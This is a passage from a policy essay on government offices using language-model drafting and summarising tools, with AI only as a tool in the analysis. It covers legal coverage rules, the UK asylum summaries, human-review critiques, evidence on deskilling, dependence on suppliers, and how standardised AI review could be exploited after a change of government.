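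Article 22 would not cover everything that shapes a decision. A summary that leaves out a doctor's note would be difficult to call a decision, even if the omission settled the case, because the summary states no outcome. The article also protects individuals, so it doesn't apply to a by-law or a policy memo.

Where the article applies, the city needs the tenant's explicit consent, a contract that makes the automation necessary, or a law that authorises it. A public authority would normally need such a law, and the law would have to give the tenant at least the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision. A legislature would then have to debate the automation openly, which Bovens and Zouridis complained had never happened with the Dutch systems. But the right to human intervention would do little to protect the tenant if the person intervening worked from the same draft.

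### The British asylum tools

The Home Office's asylum tools have become the main British test of these ideas, although no court has ruled on them. In *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson conclude that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful. They wrote the opinion for Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that opposes the tools.

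EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises the barristers' argument, much of which applies ordinary public law. A caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook relevant evidence or base a refusal on a factual error. The *Tameside* duty requires a public body to make reasonable inquiries before it decides. The barristers think this may oblige the Home Office to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias, and whether something other than AI would save as much time. They also criticise the lack of a published equality assessment.

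The barristers' most persuasive argument is that fairness gives asylum seekers a right to know that the Home Office is using AI, to know how, and to see the summary. An applicant knows what they said in the interview and could notice within minutes that the summary had the wrong year for an arrest. The caseworker, who wasn't there for the arrest, may have no reason to doubt the date. The barristers recognise that the argument is weaker for the tool that searches notes on conditions in other countries.

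The government says that people make the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office told WIRED in October 2026 that the tools only help trained caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information and "cannot be used in isolation". It added that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. Alex Norris had already told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence. If they do, most of the argument about overlooked evidence fails. Britain's 2025 data law also treats a decision as automated only if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision by a caseworker who had read the whole transcript would clearly not count as automated.

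It is disputed whether caseworkers read the interview transcript or rely on the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, describes the summary as what the decision-maker "actually reads", but nobody has published evidence of how often caseworkers open the transcript. Illingworth also reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and that 45 failed. The failure rate was 22%, compared with 9% in the pilot. If the department chose the 203 at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. It has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell whether some failures were trivial or whether the standard differed from the pilot's.

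Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. A small sample can be enough to estimate an error rate, but the applicants whose summaries were not checked depend on a caseworker to notice any errors.

Applicants can't do much to help keep decisions with officials. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the Home Office said it would not tell them about its use of AI and refused a freedom of information request for the prompts. By October it was still not telling them. According to Illingworth, neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. Open Rights Group also reports that the department confirmed it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook, and cited the pilots in explaining why. The Playbook came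 out in February 2025, before either tool's full rollout.

The borders inspector could look into this. The inspector found in 2025 that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". The inspector has also asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. An inspector who compared page logs with decisions could probably establish more about who is deciding than either side has so far.

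### Which rules reach a drafted text

Other rules on disclosure, records and human review differ most in their criteria for which tools they cover. The table shows how several would treat the hardship fund's tool if they applied to the city.

| Rule | What it covers | A drafted letter to a tenant | A drafted by-law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about a person based solely on automated processing | Only if officials follow the drafts almost automatically | No |
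| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses, including eligibility for public benefits | Probably, if the tool recommends an outcome | No |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment about a client | Yes | No |
| US budget office memo | Output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Only if the agency accepts that the draft is a principal basis | Rarely |
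| Australian social services department's AI statement | Any AI output that its staff use | The department rules out uses that significantly affect individuals | Yes, someone must check it |
| Irish departments' limits | Answers to members of parliament and journalists | No | No |

The EU's AI Act imposes the most detailed duties. Offices that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, tell people when it helped make a decision about them, and assign oversight to someone competent. The Act names automation bias as something these overseers should be aware of. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. But *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 for benefits and asylum systems.

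The Act also exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that improves the wording of a letter a caseworker has already written should fall outside the high-risk duties. A program that recommends refusing a sick tenant probably can't use the exemption, which isn't available to systems that profile people. A summarising tool is harder to classify. Its vendor would call it preparatory, which is true in the sense that the summary comes before the decision.

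A separate article of the Act requires disclosure when an AI system has generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. This could cover the published explanation of a new by-law. But the requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a city clerk who read a drafted explanation before posting it would not have to mention the model.

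Canada's directive applies more clearly to drafting in individual cases because it covers systems that only assist an official. A federal department must assess the system's impact before using it, publish the assessment, tell people that an automated system will play a part in the decision, and explain the result afterwards. A person must make the final decision in cases with the greatest impact. These requirements do not apply to a minister's memo or a regulation, since neither is a decision about a particular client.

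An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who work with them and give people a way to appeal. An agency avoids these duties for a drafting tool if it leaves the tool off the high-impact list because an official signs the letters.

Australia is still writing its rules on automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead a federal reform. If the reform covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, it would apply to another Robodebt but not to a refusal letter that a language model drafts and a caseworker signs.

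For now, individual agencies make their own commitments. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* uses a language model to compare versions of the AI statement published by the department, which was responsible for the policy behind Robodebt. Since early 2026, the department has committed to having a person check every AI output before anyone acts on it. It also requires staff training and plans a register of uses. The commitment is broader than most of the laws because it covers memos as well as letters, but the statement sets no standard for the check.

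Other institutions restrict the use of AI for particular texts. According to Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the press. The restriction is important because ministers account to parliament when they answer its questions. However, an official could still ask a model to summarise the file and then write the answer personally, so the rule does more to ensure that officials write the answer than that they do the thinking behind it.

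Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals against many federal decisions, bars its members from using AI to decide cases. Its president says the decision and the reasons must both be entirely the member's own. A person who appeals the refusal of a benefit may therefore get reasons that meet a stricter standard of authorship than those in the original refusal letter.

### Green's criticism of human-review rules

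Under several of these rules, a person's involvement reduces or removes other safeguards. The clerk's review ends the duty to disclose, and the official's signature helps keep a tool out of Article 22 and off the American high-impact list. This is reasonable if the person really checks the draft, but otherwise the public loses those safeguards and gets little in return.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this criticism more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that research suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because they promise human oversight, and can turn front-line officials into "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for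 failures they had little control over.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

More recent trials, such as the one in Los Angeles, make Green's first claim seem too pessimistic about factual checks when reviewers have enough time and clear requirements. It still looks right about hurried reviewers, misapplied rules and missing facts. His second claim doesn't depend on those results, because a government can promise review to reassure people, as the Home Office did in April, whether or not anyone has tested the reviewers.

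Several proposals accept much of this criticism but try to make review work. One would require offices to keep the prompts and drafts behind every letter, so that an auditor could compare hundreds of cases. Agencies might fear that publishing a prompt would help people tailor their applications, but they could keep it confidential and still show it to a judge. However, the log of an office's own tool would not include AI text produced elsewhere, and a post on Administrative Law Matters warns of decision-makers who copy and paste from submissions that a party wrote with AI.

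Another proposal is to test the reviewers, for example by planting faults in the drafts they review. A law requiring such tests would need to specify enough planted faults to make the results reliable. If the law required reviewers to catch at least 70% of them, an office whose reviewers catch 60% on average would still pass a test with 20 faults about one time in four. With 200 faults, it would pass about one time in 400.

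Pasquale discusses a related idea, the "thoughtfulness audits" that the law professor Adam Samaha considered for detecting rubber-stamping. Samaha had doubts about them because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, audits cost money, and the courts that want more thought don't control an agency's staffing. Planted faults partly solve the definition problem, since everyone can agree that a reviewer missed a doctor's note, but they don't show whether an official gave that note enough weight. Samaha also thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes justified because it can produce decent decisions at a tolerable cost.

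The third proposal is to cap the number of drafts at what an office's staff can review, as Ascher advises. This would be expensive at the hardship fund, where the city would need 27 reviewers instead of two to read the files behind all 240 letters in the earlier example. The tool would then save time only on the writing.

A cap would at least make the city choose openly between hiring more people, sending fewer letters, and asking the council for permission to automate part of the work. For example, the tool could approve straightforward applications by itself while people read the file behind every proposed refusal. If 40% of the drafts proposed refusal, reading those files would take 11 reviewers. Some tenants would get money they shouldn't, and others might get less than they needed. But the council would have agreed to that risk, and no caseworker would have to sign for a decision the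 software had made.

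## Whether offices can regain the skills and control they give up

A city that regrets buying a drafting tool can cancel the contract, but its officials can take the work back only if enough of them can still decide a case from the file. The gradual disempowerment argument depends heavily on whether officials still have that ability.

### Doctors who worked without AI after using it

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others,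 so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

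AI may not have caused the whole fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The doctors may have been busier. If that contributed to the fall, a city that buys a drafting tool to handle more cases could see a similar effect.

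A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After they stopped using it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start.

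Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once they stop using it. If so, an office that cancels its contract could recover. The risk would be greater for an office that keeps the tool and expects its staff to notice what it missed. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

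Spotting an adenoma during a colonoscopy is a little like noticing a doctor's note in a forty-page file, since in both cases a person may stop looking wherever the software hasn't pointed. But the endoscopist still sees the whole image, while a caseworker with a summary may never open the file. The caseworker may also have to choose between two lawful outcomes and give reasons, which a colonoscopy doesn't involve. Even within medicine the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

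### Learning and writing with a language model

Experiments with language models are closer to office work in some ways, but most of them are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved 11 fraction problems. On three further problems without it, they averaged 71% correct, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

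How people used the model seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the last fraction problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on an earlier test. Participants lost nothing by giving up, whereas an official may have to defend a decision to a tribunal. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes with the model, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

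*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help did worse once they had to work alone, and their earlier results with the AI overstated how well they would do. A manager at the hardship fund who sees a year of good letters could likewise wrongly conclude that the caseworkers could write them unaided.

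Writing with a model can also leave people knowing more. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they then took without it. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher on another test and wrote better essays. During the study session, they had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading, and had mainly asked the model to explain things.

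Students who had the model write for them submitted better essays on the first day, but the advantage had disappeared a week later. Of the ways students used the model, this is closest to how people use a drafting tool. But only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, used it this way, so the result is weak evidence about anyone who works with drafts all day.

Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Autor and others that comes closer to an official's job. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. They also cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a later test without it. Perhaps people who already know how to do a job can learn from a draft because they notice what is good or bad about it, while beginners need to work through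 the task without one.

An office could therefore lose a skill without any of its staff getting worse. Suppose everyone at the hardship fund learned to decide cases before the tool arrived and stays good at it, but a tenth of the staff leave each year. After ten years, about 35% of the original caseworkers remain. If the new caseworkers never learned to decide a case from the file, most of the office can't do it.

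Little research has followed people for long enough to test this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they were still learning the basics. *Epistemic Transfer* also cites an experiment that found no later loss of skill, and cautions that short experiments alone do not establish lasting harm.

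Studies of public employees have mostly measured what people do while they have the tool. In the field experiment in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), public-sector workers with generative AI worked 34% faster than a control group and produced work that was 17% better. The paper leaves the long-term effects for later research. The Colorado adjudicators still wrote good questions in their weeks without the model, but that trial was too short to show much about skill.

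### When staff leave as the tool arrives

An office can also lose skill by losing people. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. The Trump administration was cutting the whole federal workforce, and there is no evidence in these figures that AI caused the department's losses. But the department was planning to draft rules with Gemini while it had fewer people who could judge the drafts. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America thought the loss of subject experts made the plan especially problematic.

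A drafting tool can make such losses harder to notice. When an office without one loses a tenth of its lawyers, rules come out late and people complain. An office with one may publish at least as many rules as before, while fewer people check whether they make sense. At a conference that month, Justin Ubert of the department's transit agency predicted that people would eventually fall back into an oversight role, monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". That role might be difficult for people who have never written a rule.

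Cutting staff also makes it harder to stop using the tool. Suppose the hardship fund's forty caseworkers each work eight hours a day and the tool saves each of them an hour a day. The city cuts five jobs, and the remaining 35 caseworkers can just keep up. If the city then withdraws the tool, the work takes 320 hours a day but the staff have only 280, so the backlog grows by 200 hours a week. If hiring and training five people takes six months, the backlog will reach about 5,200 hours before they start, and adding them will only stop it from growing further.

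Canada's federal government had a much worse version of this problem with Phoenix, a payroll system that did not use language models. The government cut about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs across its departments and replaced them with about 550 at a new centre in New Brunswick, then launched Phoenix in 2016. The system paid many thousands of employees too much, too little or not at all. The government hired more pay staff, including some former advisers, but it had already shut down the old system. In 2025 it was still preparing a replacement for Phoenix.

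Even without job cuts, an office can come to depend on the time a tool saves. If a caseworker's target rises from six letters a day to eight, they can't easily go back to writing them without the tool. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries. About 80% of those who had used generative AI thought it made them more productive, and about 30% thought it had raised what their employer expected of them. In South Africa, where use was highest, more than half thought their employer expected more. The sample came from an online recruitment site and doesn't represent all public employees.

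### Suppliers, updates and procedures

A government can build its own tool and still depend on somebody else's model. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes Consult, a tool that British civil servants developed to sort responses to public consultations. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government owns the program around the model and can change its screens and instructions, but it can't keep the model available if OpenAI retires it.

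*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns policymakers that AI features often arrive switched on by default, under terms the supplier can change without notice. It advises governments to choose their models deliberately and keep the ability to work without them. The paper offers guidance and does not study what has happened to offices that ignored this advice.

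Changing models is technically easy because the hardship fund's system prompt is in plain English, which another company's model could read. But the new model may treat the same files differently. If the city runs 200 old files through both models and the recommendations differ in 24, someone has to read those 24 and decide which model was closer to what the city wants. An office with no record of what it wanted, or nobody able to judge, may prefer to stay with its supplier. If the city runs a model on its own machines, it avoids surprise updates but needs staff who can maintain the model.

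Procedures can be harder to replace than the model. Drafting tools have not been in use long enough to become as tangled as the old Dutch benefit systems. But if the hardship fund redesigns its application form to make it easier for the model to read, or stops asking caseworkers to keep their own notes, cancelling the contract will not bring back the old form or the notes.

Many officials still use these tools on their own initiative, which makes the tools easier for individuals to give up but harder for agencies to withdraw. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 65% of their EU respondents used generative AI at work, while only 19% reported that their organisation had adopted AI. Across all the countries surveyed, 11% of respondents had used some kind of AI at work and stopped. An agency has no contract to cancel when its staff chose the tools themselves, and banning ChatGPT may only push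 them to use it secretly. A caseworker who leaves may also take the only copy of a useful prompt.

### What a new government inherits

The political scientist Andrew Peterson gives a different reason why control might be hard to regain. Peterson (2026) argues in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that reforms that make AI easier to supervise can also make the administration easier for a later government to manipulate. A language model's output is uncertain, so an agency that wants to rely on it has to add fixed criteria, standard reasons and records, which determine whether an action passes review or gets flagged. Overseers can then see when someone departs from the rules, but insiders can also learn exactly what will pass review.

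Suppose the city has a program that checks every proposed change to the hardship fund's policy against the by-law and past tribunal rulings. A new mayor wants to refuse applicants from a district that voted for an opponent. The program flags a rule that names the district. The mayor's staff try a rule about length of residence, then one about types of tenancy, and keep rewording until a version passes and still excludes most of the district. If each version has a 2% chance of passing, excluding most of the district and staying in force long enough to matter, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with five attempts and about 64% with fifty.

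Peterson's formal model has three stages. The government starts with certain safeguards, such as limits on who can test proposals, separation between those who test and those who put policies into effect, and quick appeals. It then decides how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the review, under pressure to save money. Finally a new government takes over, which may be democratic or autocratic. If it is autocratic, the probability that it succeeds in escaping democratic control is:

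**F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × exp(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs**

F₀ is the probability that openly illegal abuse succeeds. The other terms describe abuse that passes review: x is the share of official decisions that go through the AI system, s is how standardised the review is (from 0 to 1), η is how easily insiders can exploit it, and μ₀ is the weakness that would exist anyway. Better safeguards lower η and μ₀. The table uses invented numbers, with x = 0.5, η = 1 and μ₀ = 0.1.

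| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Either succeeds (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 42% | 51% |

In this example, some standardisation lowers the total risk a lot because it makes blatant abuse easy to detect. Further standardisation prevents little additional abuse of that kind but makes the system more predictable for insiders who want to exploit it, so the total risk rises again.

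How widely an agency uses AI also affects how it reviews cases. If its staff can examine 1,000 unclear cases a year, they can take one in five from a system that handles 5,000 cases, but only one in ten from a system that handles 10,000. The agency has to settle the rest by fixed criteria. A budget crisis that leads it to use AI more widely therefore tends to standardise the review as well, and the safeguards may not improve as quickly.

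Peterson expects a democratic government to undo only part of the change after the crisis. It would keep the records because they are useful, and repair the most exploitable procedures until further repairs no longer seemed worthwhile. Peterson's model doesn't independently establish this prediction. In the model, the government can't reduce the scale of the AI system in the short term, so some of the difficulty of reversing delegation is an assumption.

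The reversal in the table also depends on assumptions. Peterson acknowledges that the effect could disappear if standardising a procedure clears up grey areas in the law so quickly that insiders have less to exploit. The model is not based on data, but researchers could test its prediction that after a change of government, agencies with broad and highly standardised AI systems will take more actions that comply with every procedure and still provoke public disputes.

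Peterson expects the problem to be smaller where AI only advises. That should include a tool that drafts letters for caseworkers who read the files, but not one whose drafts caseworkers nearly always sign. Peterson also doesn't recommend keeping fewer records. An auditor could see every prompt and draft at the hardship fund even if the mayor's staff were not allowed to run unlimited test versions through the checking program.

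### Systems that governments have withdrawn

Governments have managed to abandon automated systems. From 2015 the British Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. It dropped the tool in August 2020 when it faced a legal challenge. Officials could keep deciding applications because they had made the final decisions all along and still worked there.

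Michigan also ended its automatic fraud findings, and Australia ended its income averaging, but in both cases repairing the harm took much longer than stopping the system. Both governments acted only after years of complaints and legal pressure, so these cases are better evidence that a government can withdraw a system than that it will do so promptly.

A drafting tool should be easier to withdraw than a payroll system, since officials can write a letter without it. As long as the hardship fund's forty caseworkers still know how to decide a case, the visa tool is probably the better comparison. If the city dismisses half of them, Phoenix becomes the better one. Existing rules rarely require anyone to check which example an office resembles.

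An office could check whether its caseworkers are losing skills by using an arrangement that the Polish centres had for other reasons. The city could switch the tool off on one randomly chosen day each week, which would mean giving up a fifth of the time the tool saves. On those days, it could include among the files a few old cases in which an easily missed doctor's note matters. If caseworkers used the note in 85% of these cases in the first month and in 60% two years later, the city would learn of the decline while it still employed some of the people who could teach the skill.
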